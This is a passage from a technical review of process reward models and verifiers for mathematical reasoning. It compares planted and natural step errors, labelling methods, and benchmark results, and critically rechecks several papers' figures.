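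Mukherjee and colleagues go further and hide most of the solution from the checker. A language model lists the earlier steps that each step relies on. It then checks the step's mathematics without any context, and its logic against only the listed steps. If an otherwise correct step depends on a wrong one, a program marks it as an accumulation error. Checking steps this way made error identification 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate. When the checker sees only 3 + 3 = 7, later steps that use the 7 can't influence its judgement. But if it still accepts the sum, the program won't mark later steps as accumulation errors for relying on it.

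### Longer chains that follow from a planted error

Chi and Wang built longer carried-through errors for *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, using formal logic so that a program could check every step. Their procedure can be followed on a short invented example. Three rules and one fact apply to Mia's journey to work:

- Mia either cycles or takes the bus, never both.
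- She either takes the bus or buys a coffee on the way, never both.
- She either buys a coffee or brings a flask, never both.
- Today she cycled.

The program builds the correct chain backwards from the target conclusion, keeping only structures in which a symbolic prover can derive each step from what is already known. For Mia, the correct chain goes from no bus to a coffee to no flask.

Suppose the program plants the error in step 1, where the rule requires exactly one of two statements to be true. One suitable error is to misread the rule as requiring both to be true or both to be false, which gives "she took the bus". The prover then checks whether this conclusion follows from what came before, in which case the program would discard the example. It doesn't follow, so the program keeps the error and recomputes the later steps from it.

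| Step | Correct chain | Error carried through | Error isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She cycled, so she didn't take the bus. | She cycled, so she took the bus. | She cycled, so she took the bus. |
| 2 | She didn't take the bus, so she bought a coffee. | She took the bus, so she didn't buy a coffee. | She didn't take the bus, so she bought a coffee. |
| 3 | She bought a coffee, so she didn't bring a flask. | She didn't buy a coffee, so she brought a flask. | She bought a coffee, so she didn't bring a flask. |

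A reader who has never seen the rules can tell that steps 1 and 2 of the isolated version contradict each other. The carried-through version breaks a rule only in step 1, and the reader has to apply the rule to the fact that Mia cycled to see this.

Finally, a language model turns both chains into prose with the same names and background story. Its instructions forbid words such as "error" and "wrong" from the faulty step onwards. This guards against phrases that reveal the error, such as "Incorrectly substitute" in PRMBench. The prover's check is also stricter than GPT-4o's check in PRM-BiasBench, which let harmless assumptions through.

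The method doesn't always produce a false result for later steps to use. In one of the two printed examples, the faulty chain leaves out a step that a later one needs, but its remaining conclusions all match those in the correct chain. In the other, the error is in the last step, so no later step uses it. Fifteen per cent of the 20,000 training chains have a missing prerequisite, a repeated step or a circular argument, errors that need not introduce a false statement.

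### What five general models found

Chi and Wang tested five general language models on 100 of their chains, each with 7 to 10 steps. "First error" is the share of chains in which the model identified the earliest unsupported step. "All steps" is the share of steps the model correctly classified as valid or invalid.

| Model | First error | All steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.160 | 0.479 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.103 | 0.632 |
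| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.333 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5 | 0.575 | 0.866 |
| Gemini-3.1 | 0.825 | 0.941 |

Chi and Wang conclude from the gap between the columns that finding the first error is more than ordinary step classification. But compounding misjudgements could produce much of this gap. To locate an error at step k from step-by-step verdicts, a model must approve k − 1 sound steps and reject the next one. If it judges each step correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it locates the error with probability pᵏ. For GPT-5, 0.866⁴ is 0.56, and for Gemini-3.1, 0.941³ is 0.83. Both are close to the reported figures, so the gap doesn't require any special difficulty in finding the first error if the errors typically come at step 3 or 4, but Chi and Wang don't report their positions.

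The second column also depends on how the later steps are labelled. For training, Chi and Wang label the planted error and everything after it as invalid, even steps that follow correctly from the wrong result. If the test uses the same labels and the error is at step 4 of 8, a model that finds it but approves the sound inferences that follow gets only half of the steps right. GPT-4o's 0.479 may partly reflect a different definition of a valid step.

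The number of chains behind each figure is uncertain too. A share of 100 chains has to be a whole percentage, but only GPT-4o's first-error score is a whole number. Perhaps the researchers dropped answers they couldn't read, in which case the models may have been scored on slightly different sets of chains. The differences between the best and worst models are too large for this to matter much.

All five are general models that answered prompts about logic problems, so their scores provide little direct evidence about PRMs on mathematics. The scores also don't show that carrying an error through makes it harder to find, because the study has no control with an isolated error. That control would be easy to add, since the program already has both chains and could join the planted step to the correct continuation, as in the last column of Mia's table.

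### Does training on these chains help with mathematics?

Chi and Wang also trained PRMs on their chains and tested one on the mathematical problems of ProcessBench. Llama-3.1-8B had an average F1 of 4.1 out of 100 before training, 10.0 after training on 5,000 chains and 19.2 after training on 20,000. On olympiad problems, its F1 fell from 5.3 to 4.1 with 5,000 chains but rose to 18.6 with 20,000.

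Even the final average is below the 26.6 that *Stop Summation* reports for the RLHFlow PRM, one of the weaker mathematical PRMs. The model started at 4.1, so it could probably barely do the task, and some of the gain may come from learning to give usable step verdicts at all. Chi and Wang call the transfer preliminary. They did not train a comparison model on isolated errors, so their result doesn't show that carrying the errors through caused the improvement.

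On logic problems, the trained PRMs chose better answers from eight candidates than the untrained models did, with average accuracy rising from 0.528 to 0.591 for Llama and from 0.567 to 0.615 for Qwen. It is unclear whether the Llama PRM also beats a simple majority vote, because the paper reports an average of 0.574 for the vote, but the individual scores it lists for the vote average 0.609. The misprint is probably in the vote's score for problems about time, which is higher than the share of problems with at least one correct candidate. That is impossible, so the PRM may still be ahead.

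### Finding where an error began

A checker that misses a wrong step may flag a later step that follows from it, and so locate the error in the wrong place. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, try to correct for this with PRO, a procedure for prompting general language models. The model checks whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and whether it supports the next step. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the model breaks that part of the solution into smaller pieces and checks again. If an inconsistency persists, the model lists up to five steps that might have caused it, rewrites each one, and checks which rewrite removes the inconsistency.

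The second check can't expose an error that the rest of the solution carries through consistently. The step 7 × 5 = 35 follows from the false sum 3 + 3 = 7, so only the first check can catch the false sum. If that check misses it, PRO marks the solution correct and doesn't look for the source of an error. The procedure can help when later steps aren't fully consistent with the error, or when the checker happens to flag one of them.

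Wang, Yang and colleagues compared PRO with GoV, a method that checks blocks of reasoning in order, on 400 solutions to school problems from ProcessBench. The reported percentages correspond to 207 wrong solutions and 193 correct ones. With DeepSeek-V3.2, PRO located the first error in two more wrong solutions than GoV did. It located four more with Llama-3.3-70B and the same number with Qwen2.5-32B. With Qwen2.5-72B it located twelve more, but it also rejected thirteen more correct solutions.

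PRO's advantage over GoV was larger on an artificial task, Number Triangle Summation, in which later sums depend on earlier ones. With Llama-3.3-70B, GoV's score fell from 99.4 per cent at size 2 to 90.6, 72.3 and 46.6 at sizes 4, 6 and 8. PRO's fell from 98.4 to 94.1, 79.8 and 56.5. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute PRO's growing lead to the longer distance between an error and its visible effects.

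Larger triangles also contain more sums to check. If each row adds neighbouring numbers in the row above, as the name suggests, the four sizes need 1, 6, 15 and 28 additions. A checker that misjudged 2 per cent of additions at random would judge every addition correctly in 98, 89, 74 and 57 per cent of triangles of those sizes. The number of additions could therefore explain most of the fall with size, even if a carried-through error were no harder to catch than an isolated one.

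## Errors that models make on their own, and training labels that hide them

Most of the experiments so far used planted errors. The errors a language model makes on its own aren't drawn from a list of error types, and its later steps may build on the mistake, ignore it or correct it. *ProcessBench*, the collection that PRM-BiasBench altered, contains models' own mistakes, so it shows how far the results on planted errors also hold for natural ones.

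### Finding the first mistake

Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the 3,400 solutions. Of these, 400 are for problems from GSM8K, and 1,000 each are for problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, another olympiad-level collection. Half of the solutions in each set end in the right answer. People with doctoral-level training in mathematics read each solution alongside a reference solution, and marked the earliest wrong step or judged every step correct. They counted miscalculations, invalid deductions, unwarranted assumptions, misused concepts and missing conditions as errors, but they didn't have to record the kind of error. ProcessBench therefore can't show whether PRMs miss unwarranted assumptions more often than miscalculations.

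Three experts checked each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The Qwen team, which built the collection, discarded the roughly 30 per cent of solutions on which no three experts gave the same verdict. Among the Omni-MATH solutions it kept, the first three experts agreed on only 47.8 per cent of the erroneous ones, compared with 80.1 per cent of the correct ones. The remaining mistakes are probably easier to recognise than the average mistake a model makes, because experts could agree on them.

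A model taking the test has the same task as the experts. A PRM's answer is the first step that it scores below a threshold, or "no error" if there is none. Its result combines two accuracies:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of erroneous solutions in which the model locates the error at exactly the right step, and b is the share of correct solutions that it passes. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it stays low if either accuracy is low. A PRM that approves everything has a = 0, so its F1 is 0, whereas its PRMBench score would be about 46.

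### Four sets of labels

Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRMs on four sets of labels and tested them on ProcessBench. The table gives percentages for the easiest and hardest of ProcessBench's four parts, and the F1 averaged over all four.

| Training labels | Solutions | GSM8K: error located | GSM8K: correct passed | Omni-MATH: error located | Omni-MATH: correct passed | Mean F1 |
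|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 46.4 | 95.9 | 4.0 | 95.0 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 62.3 | 91.2 | 12.1 | 54.4 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 44.0 | 99.0 | 22.3 | 95.4 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 53.1 | 95.3 | 29.8 | 86.3 | 56.5 |

The PRM in the first row located the error in about 30 of the 759 erroneous Omni-MATH solutions. Its F1 there is 7.7, although a plain average of its two accuracies would be a respectable-looking 49.5. It may not have approved all of the other 96 per cent of erroneous solutions, because naming the wrong step also counts as a failure. But it raised a false alarm in only 5 per cent of the correct solutions, so it probably seldom flagged a step before the error, and most of its failures must be solutions that it approved or in which it flagged a step too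 late.

The PRM in the second row rejected almost half of the correct Omni-MATH solutions and still located only 12.1 per cent of the errors. Both PRMs are bad at identifying where a hard solution goes wrong.

### How a wrong step gets a good label

Zhang and colleagues blame the model that completes the solutions, because it can reach a right answer from a wrong step or a wrong answer from a correct one.

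Suppose the first step of Jeff's solution contains the error 3 + 3 = 7. The completer finishes the solution eight times. In six of them it computes 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 without using the 7, and in the other two it continues with 7 × 5 = 35. The soft label for the step is 6/8 = 0.75. The hard label is 1, which trains the PRM to rate 3 + 3 = 7 as a good step.

The solution itself may continue with 7 × 5 = 35. If no completion recovers from there, step 2 gets the label 0 and becomes the first step labelled as an error, even though its arithmetic is correct. A PRM that had learned these labels perfectly would mark step 2 as the first error, and ProcessBench would count that as a failure to locate the error.

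These labels are correct if the PRM is meant to estimate success, since a completer that recovers three times in four gives the step a 75 per cent chance. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to using such labels to find errors, because a step's score depends on what comes after it.

The opposite mistake is easy to quantify. If a single completion reaches the right answer with probability c, and the eight are independent, the hard label is 1 with probability

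1 − (1 − c)⁸

For c = 0.1 this is 57 per cent. The formula gives the same result for a wrong step that the completer repairs one time in ten and for a correct step in a hard problem that the completer solves one time in ten. In the second case, 43 per cent of the correct steps get the label 0. This could explain why the PRM trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels rejected so many correct olympiad solutions. However, the two Monte Carlo data sets differ in too many ways to show why only one of the PRMs became so strict.

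Zhang and colleagues tried a range of thresholds for how many successes a step needs to be labelled good, and results on both ProcessBench and best-of-8 selection got worse as the threshold rose. Requiring seven successes out of eight would change the label for 3 + 3 = 7 to 0, but a correct step from which the completer succeeds half the time would then pass only 3.5 per cent of the time.

### Asking a judge as well

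The middle rows of the table give the cleanest comparison because only the labels differ, not the solutions. For the third row, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model, read each solution and judged its steps. On Omni-MATH, its labels gave an F1 of 36.1, against 19.8 for the Monte Carlo labels. On GSM8K, the Monte Carlo labels did better, with 74.0 against 60.9. This fits the explanation, because solutions to school problems that reach the right answer nearly always have sound steps, which makes success a good stand-in for correctness.

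The PRM trained on human labels did best overall with the least data, even though PRM800K contains only MATH problems. Human labels are expensive, so Zhang and colleagues used the judge to filter the Monte Carlo data, as they did for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. The judge and Monte Carlo labels agreed on the first error in only about 40 per cent of the solutions. A PRM trained on only the solutions where they agreed did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels.

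The filter would drop Jeff's solution with the 7, because the judge should mark step 1 as wrong and the Monte Carlo labels should mark step 2. It removes misleading labels without replacing them, so the training data contains fewer errors that a completer can easily repair. The released Qwen-7B and Qwen-72B nevertheless have average F1 scores of 73.5 and 78.3. Filtering can't fully explain such high scores, because in the smaller experiment, training on filtered data worked only as well as training on the judge's labels.

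Hard and soft labels performed about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise had hidden the difference, and that giving a correct step a soft label below 1 makes it harder for the PRM to learn to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

In 521 of the ProcessBench solutions, the final answer is right but the experts found a wrong step. Such solutions make up 3.5 per cent of those with right answers in GSM8K, 18.8 per cent in MATH, 32.2 per cent in OlympiadBench and 51.8 per cent in Omni-MATH. Their errors are like Jeff's isolated error, where 3 + 3 = 7 did not change the final answer, except that the models made them on their own.

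Comparing right-answer and wrong-answer cases also helps separate a PRM's failure to detect errors from the effect of its training target. Only a PRM trained on step correctness should penalise an error equally whether or not it makes the final answer wrong. The table shows the percentage of errors each PRM located. Zhang and colleagues reported results for the right-answer cases and for all erroneous solutions, and the wrong-answer figures are derived from these by subtraction.

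| PRM | MATH: answer right | MATH: answer wrong | OlympiadBench: right | OlympiadBench: wrong | Omni-MATH: right | Omni-MATH: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd data | 10 | 21 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Skywork-7B | 27 | 47 | 14 | 19 | 13 | 14 |
| Qwen model trained on human labels | 50 | 48 | 32 | 37 | 28 | 31 |
| Qwen-7B | 68 | 68 | 48 | 58 | 56 | 55 |

On MATH, the results are consistent with the PRMs' training targets. The two PRMs that estimate success found errors roughly half as often when the final answer was right as when it was wrong, while the other two found both kinds about equally often. Some of the apparent failure of success-probability PRMs to detect errors therefore comes from their target, but most of it does not. Skywork-7B missed more than half of the errors that led to a wrong answer on MATH, and 86 per cent of them on Omni-MATH.

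Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 27.8 per cent for Skywork-7B on the right-answer cases, averaged over the four parts. This average gives GSM8K equal weight, though it has only seven such cases, and Skywork-7B located the error in four of them. Its rate over all 521 cases is 16.5 per cent.

Best-of-N can't reveal these failures because it counts only final answers. In best-of-8 selection, the PRM trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels averaged 65.9 per cent and the one trained on human labels averaged 64.9, the reverse of their order on ProcessBench. The gap is small, and a simple majority vote scored higher than both at 66.2, so the safer conclusion is that best-of-8 hardly distinguishes PRMs that differ greatly in their ability to find errors.

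Solutions with a wrong step but a right final answer also complicate training on final answers. Jia and colleagues train a PRM without any step labels. The PRM gives each step an error probability, and it is trained so that a weighted average of these, with more weight on the higher ones, predicts whether the final answer is wrong. When they used only the highest probability, the PRM soon put all its information into the last step and became an ORM. The method assumes that the final answer is wrong if and only if at least one step is wrong. Such a solution breaks this assumption, and its label wrongly implies that every step is correct.

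Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, instead allow for an error to be put right. Their PRM estimates two probabilities at each step: b, that the step breaks reasoning which was sound until then, and r, that it repairs reasoning which was not. If g is the probability that the reasoning was sound before the step, the probability afterwards is

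g(1 − b) + (1 − g)r

For Jeff's isolated error, the PRM might output b = 0.9 at step 1, so g falls from 1 to 0.1. If step 2 goes back to 6 × 5 = 30, with b = 0 and r = 0.8, g rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. The first score still shows the error, and the last reflects the recovery. Gan and colleagues report average gains over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM of 5.6 per cent in guided search and 2.1 per cent in reinforcement learning, but those tests measure answers and provide little evidence about whether the PRM locates errors better.

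### Lucky guesses in science and mathematics

In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call a right answer from a faulty derivation a "lucky guess". In their example, a solution calculates the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for the circumference, 2πr, and gets 4π. The correct formula, πr², gives the same answer only when the radius is 2. Experts checked responses to 2,500 science and mathematics questions and classed 16.98 per cent of the responses as lucky guesses.

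The benchmark has 2,530 solutions to university-level problems. CompassVerifier detected the faulty derivation in 4.66 per cent of the lucky guesses, and three other specialised verifiers did so in 9 to 12 per cent. These low rates are unsurprising because most of these verifiers were built to compare a final answer with a reference answer. General language models did better, from 22.14 per cent for Qwen3-4B to 45.92 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

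Two features of the test push these rates down. Wang, Guo and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B judge every candidate solution eight times and kept only those on which its verdicts differed, so a rate near one half is about what one would expect from that model. The prompt also tells general models to presume that a derivation is correct unless they find a fundamental error, which favours approval. On all the mathematics problems in the benchmark, GPT-5 with extended reasoning judged 86.67 per cent of the solutions correctly, so a capable verifier can do much better than the lucky-guess figures suggest.

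Overlooking lucky guesses makes training less effective on average. The team trained Qwen3-14B-Base twice, once rewarding every right answer and once rewarding only right answers whose derivation GPT-OSS-120B also approved. The second reward raised the average over seven benchmarks from 43.15 to 47.07 per cent, but it lowered the result on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge, from 41.26 to 31.60.

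### Verifiers that write out their checks

A generative verifier is a language model that writes an analysis of each step before giving its verdict. Used this way, OpenAI's o1-mini reached an average F1 of 87.9 on ProcessBench in 2024, well above any of the PRMs.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, divide the failures of such verifiers into three kinds. In a false acceptance, the verifier passes a solution that contains an error. In a false rejection, it flags a step in a correct solution. In the third kind, it rejects a flawed solution but flags the wrong step. ProcessBench's accuracy on erroneous solutions counts false acceptances and wrongly located errors together, so the 4.0 per cent above is hard to interpret.

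The team found that false acceptances often came with superficial checks. In one case the solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, and Qwen3-8B repeated the result without redoing the calculation, which gives x + 59. False rejections could be just as superficial, as when the model treated a complaint about wording as an error of reasoning. The team therefore suspected that the model leans towards a verdict before it writes the analysis.

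To test this, they collected erroneous solutions that Qwen3-8B, in 16 attempts, had sometimes passed and sometimes rejected at the right step. They recorded the model's internal state at the paragraph break just before it discussed the wrong step, and subtracted the average state before acceptances from the average before rejections:

d = mean(h before a true rejection) − mean(h before a false acceptance)

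Adding a multiple of d to the state at every paragraph break made the verifier stricter and cut false acceptances by a third on the MATH part of ProcessBench. A second vector, built from correct solutions, made the verifier more lenient and cut false rejections by 56.5 per cent. Both figures are the best from a range of layers and strengths tried on those same problems, so they probably overstate the effect somewhat. After the change, the verifier also did the arithmetic in the bandage problem that the expression came from, and stated the correct result.

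The attempts used to build d show that the verifier could find these errors but often didn't. In those cases it needed to be stricter, but it didn't need more mathematical knowledge. Strictness explains only part of the failures, though. Applying the stricter vector to every solution also caused more false rejections, so the team added a small classifier that estimates whether a solution is correct and chooses the direction accordingly. This raised Qwen3-8B's average F1 from 69.9 to 72.3, about the same as a majority vote over four attempts, with a quarter of the computation. On Omni-MATH, the model still failed to locate 38 per cent of the errors.

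### Mistakes by stronger models

The models that wrote the ProcessBench solutions are now old and weak. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad problems. Most of the problems are open-ended, such as proofs with no final answer to compare. Experts spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked 780 steps as wrong, including every step that followed from an earlier mistake and any step that used a result without justifying it.

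Qwen-72B's F1 score for locating first errors fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 here. Qwen-7B's score fell to 32.5 and Skywork-7B's to 8.4. Llama-3.3-70B's score, when it was prompted as a generative verifier, fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker generative verifiers approved nearly every step. Even a relatively strong open verifier, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted a general claim that the solution had proved for only one input.

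Skywork-7B failed differently. When Pandit and colleagues had it judge every step, its accuracies on correct and on wrong steps averaged only 38.5 per cent. An average below 50 means that it approved a larger share of the wrong steps than of the correct ones. This may be because its scores rise towards the end of a solution, where the wrong steps accumulate under this grading.

A model that flipped a coin for "error" or "no error" and then picked one of about nine steps at random would score an F1 of about 10 at locating errors. Qwen-72B scores well above that, and Skywork-7B slightly below. Pandit and colleagues describe the PRMs as far below random guessing because they give a guesser an F1 of 50, which would require naming the exact step in half of the erroneous solutions.

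GPT-5 did best, with an F1 of 69.7 for finding the first wrong step and 75.7 for judging every step. Longer reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's F1 on single steps from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning effort to 74.6 at its highest. Voting over many short attempts did not really improve the results of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

In the 2026 study of strictness, the highest score on ProcessBench was 72.3, by Qwen3-8B. The highest on Hard2Verify was 51.1, by FARE-20B, a model fine-tuned for evaluation that had scored 41.5 without the added vectors. o1-mini has scored higher on ProcessBench (87.9) and GPT-5 on Hard2Verify (69.7), but the study's verifiers are open and fairly small. The Hard2Verify percentages are based on 158 erroneous solutions and only 42 correct ones. With the vectors, FARE-20B located 14 more errors, which is solid evidence of improvement, but it gained only two cases on correct solutions.

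### Do planted and natural errors give the same ranking?

Five PRMs have results on both PRMBench, where GPT-4o planted the errors, and ProcessBench.

| PRM | Planted errors: PRMScore | Natural errors: ProcessBench F1 | ProcessBench F1, MATH only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 47.0 | 31.5 | 29.5 |
| Qwen model trained on human labels | 58.3 | 56.5 | 62.6 |
| Skywork-7B | 65.1 | 42.1 | 53.6 |
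| Qwen-7B | 65.5 | 73.5 | 77.6 |
| Qwen-72B | 68.2 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

The rankings largely agree, with a rank correlation of 0.9. The correlation is still 0.9 using the lower PRMScore that Song and colleagues also report for Skywork-7B, 36.2. This suggests that PRMs that find planted errors well tend to find natural ones well too, but it is weak evidence of a general rule because there are only five PRMs, four of them built on Qwen mathematics models.

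Skywork-7B and Qwen-7B are 0.4 points apart on the planted errors in PRMBench and 31 points apart on the natural ones in ProcessBench. Harder problems in ProcessBench explain some of this difference, since PRMBench draws on MATH, but the gap is still 24 points on the MATH part of ProcessBench. Scoring also matters. ProcessBench requires a model to locate the exact first error, and the Qwen team set Skywork's threshold where it worked best on GSM8K, which may not suit harder problems. On OlympiadBench, Skywork-7B passed only 31.9 per cent of the correct solutions.

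Pandit and colleagues object to planted errors because they may not resemble the ones that models make. Their results suggest that any resemblance could also fade over time. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver of the three, more easily than mistakes by the other two. Natural errors thus get harder to detect as models improve, while the errors that GPT-4o wrote into PRMBench stay the same.

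## Training reward models on injected hallucinations and generated errors

Planting an error in a correct solution creates a step that is known to be wrong, so planted errors can be used for training as well as testing. Monte Carlo labels are less reliable here because they can mark a step like 3 + 3 = 7 as good when the model completing the solution often recovers from it. But a process reward model trained on planted errors may learn how the error writer phrases mistakes instead of what makes them wrong. It would then do well on similar planted errors but badly on errors that models make on their own.

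In *Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Language Model Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Du and Luo (2024) made an early attempt to train reward models on injected hallucinations. They sorted errors into six types and trained a separate detector for each. They call the six detectors together FG-PRM, for fine-grained process reward model.

### Six types of error

The examples below are theirs. The last column is an addition that lists what a checker has to compare the step with.

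| Type | What is wrong with the step | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | It misstates information from the question | Someone gives away 2 of 5 apples, and the solution says 3 | The question |
| Logical inconsistency | It contradicts another step or the final answer | A week has 7 days, so it has 6 × 24 = 144 hours | The other steps |
| Instruction inconsistency | It doesn't do what the question asks | The question asks for 25 ÷ 100 as a fraction, and the solution gives 0.25 | The question |
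| Calculation error | Its calculation or inference is wrong | 2 × (4 + 3) = 16 | Arithmetic or logic |
| Factual inconsistency | It contradicts a known fact | The capital of Australia is Sydney | Knowledge |
| Fabrication | It contains a claim that nobody can verify | Atlantis has about 1.2 million inhabitants | Knowledge |

Detecting factual errors takes a different kind of knowledge from detecting calculation errors. A model that has learned to add can reject 3 + 3 = 7, as well as wrong sums it has never seen, but knowing one fact doesn't help it check an unrelated one. Li and colleagues mention a solution that takes a mile to be 1.5 kilometres. If the question doesn't give the conversion, a model has to know it already, because comparing the solution's lines won't reveal the mistake.

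In mathematics, factual errors and calculation errors are hard to separate. One of the printed factual errors gives the absolute value of a complex number as √(a² + b³), where the second exponent should also be 2. The instructions for writing calculation errors suggest using a circle's perimeter formula when the problem asks for its area. Both errors are wrong formulas, but each is assigned to a different detector. A detector gets no credit for flagging the other's error, so the scores by type depend on classifying errors correctly as well as detecting them.

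### How Llama wrote the errors

Llama-3-70B injected the errors in two stages. It first read a correct solution up to a certain step and judged whether a given type of error could be injected at that step. A calculation error needs a calculation or formula, a context inconsistency needs a detail repeated from the question, and a factual inconsistency needs a real-world fact, such as the number of days in a week.

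If the step was suitable, Llama received the problem, the correct steps so far, instructions for the type of error and two worked examples. It then wrote the next step with that error and, ideally, no other. The original steps became positive training examples and the new ones negative. The data set has 12,000 examples, about 2,000 for each type of error. As described, the procedure stops at the wrong step, so the detectors are not trained on errors carried into later steps.

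Li and colleagues checked 50 injections of each type by hand. They judged 88 per cent of the context inconsistencies and all of the fabrications to be successful, with the other types within that range. To count as successful, an injection had to match its type, be plausible in context and fit the logic of the problem. The criteria didn't explicitly require it to be wrong, and at least one of the successful examples printed in the paper isn't wrong.

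The problem in that case gives a triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13 and asks for the distance between the centres of its inscribed and circumscribed circles. Llama's "instruction inconsistency" is a step that calculates the triangle's area as ½ × 5 × 12 = 30. The calculation is correct and the original solution includes it three steps later, so training a detector on this label teaches it to reject a useful step.

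Another success is a real misquotation that does not change the answer. The problem defines f(x) = 4x⁷ + x⁵ + 3x² − 2x + c and asks which c makes f(−1) = 0. The injected step writes 4x⁵ + x³ for the first two terms. Every odd power of −1 is −1, so both versions have the same value at x = −1 and the answer is still c = 0. As with the assumption about remainders in PRM-BiasBench, penalising the step makes sense only for a step-correctness PRM.

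### Scores by type

Li and colleagues tested the detectors on two sets of errors. The first set contained injected errors held back from training. The second contained errors that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 made in solving 50 problems from MATH. Three graduate students marked these errors by type and agreed with each other 79 per cent of the time. For comparison, GPT-3.5 itself and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, two general models now long out of date, were prompted to find the same errors. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

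| Type | Injected: FG-PRM | Injected: GPT-3.5 | Injected: Claude | Natural: FG-PRM | Natural: GPT-3.5 | Natural: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | 0.488 | 0.415 | 0.448 | 0.526 | 0.442 | 0.434 |
| Logical inconsistency | 0.549 | 0.522 | 0.388 | 0.575 | 0.552 | 0.460 |
| Instruction inconsistency | 0.529 | 0.453 | 0.493 | 0.513 | 0.510 | 0.478 |
| Calculation error | 0.398 | 0.360 | 0.275 | 0.377 | 0.377 | 0.359 |
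| Factual inconsistency | 0.422 | 0.428 | 0.373 | 0.426 | 0.487 | 0.428 |
| Fabrication | 0.608 | 0.900 | 0.963 | 0.484 | 0.840 | 0.758 |
| Average | 0.499 | 0.513 | 0.490 | 0.484 | 0.535 | 0.486 |

GPT-3.5 has the highest average on both injected and natural errors, despite not being trained for the task. FG-PRM leads on four types of injected error, scoring 0.03 to 0.04 above the better of GPT-3.5 and Claude. On natural errors, it is clearly ahead only on context inconsistencies. The table uses recalculated natural-error averages for GPT-3.5 and Claude because the paper's figures, 0.531 and 0.503, don't match their columns.

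Even FG-PRM's lead over GPT-3.5 on injected calculation errors is doubtful. Li and colleagues print F1 scores of 0.398 for FG-PRM and 0.360 for GPT-3.5. But the precision and recall they report, 0.413 and 0.546 for FG-PRM and 0.424 and 0.541 for GPT-3.5, give F1 scores of 0.47 and 0.48, which are nearly equal.

FG-PRM is weakest at detecting calculation errors, and the example showcased in the paper contains one that it missed. The problem is to find the surface area of a box with edges 5, 7 and 11. Step 6 of the solution works out 2(5)(7) + 2(7)(11) + 2(5)(11) as 74 + 154 + 110 = 338, but the first product is 70, so the total should be 334. FG-PRM gave this step 0.87, and an ordinary PRM gave it 0.72. Step 7 garbles the sum in a different way, and there FG-PRM's score for logical inconsistency fell to 0.07 while the ordinary PRM still gave 0.80. Li and colleagues present the case as a success,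 which is true only of step 7. FG-PRM detected that step's mismatch with an earlier line but accepted the false multiplication in step 6, much as the small models in *The Validation Gap* did.

The FG-PRM paper attributes the general models' lead on factual inconsistencies and fabrications to their larger size and greater factual knowledge. This explanation fits the fabrications well. For example, one injected step claims that the "Chrono Vector", a recent discovery by a Dr Sophia Patel, has changed the formula for the cross product. A model with broad factual knowledge can recognise that the Chrono Vector doesn't exist. FG-PRM was trained on about 2,000 fabrications and still reached only 0.608, so the training evidently didn't make up for missing knowledge.

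The explanation works less well for factual inconsistencies. GPT-3.5 led by only 0.006 on injected errors of this type, and Claude, which was best at detecting injected fabrications, did worse than FG-PRM. A model can easily miss one wrong exponent in a formula even if it has learned the correct one, but an invented scientist stands out in an algebra problem. All three detectors did worse on natural fabrications than on those Llama injected, which suggests that the injected ones were unusually easy to detect.

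Compared with an ordinary PRM, the typed training raised recall on factual inconsistencies from 0.352 to 0.462. Recall on calculation errors stayed at about 0.54, although precision improved. A likely reason for the difference is that ordinary training data for mathematical PRMs already contains many wrong calculations but few false statements about the world.

### Choosing among 64 solutions

Li and colleagues also used the detectors for best-of-N selection. Llama-3-70B generated 64 solutions to each of 100 GSM8K and 100 MATH problems, and each verifier picked one solution per problem. With Longformer, a small language model designed for long texts, as the base model, the shares of correct answers were as follows.

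| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary PRM | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| FG-PRM | 0.94 | 0.57 |

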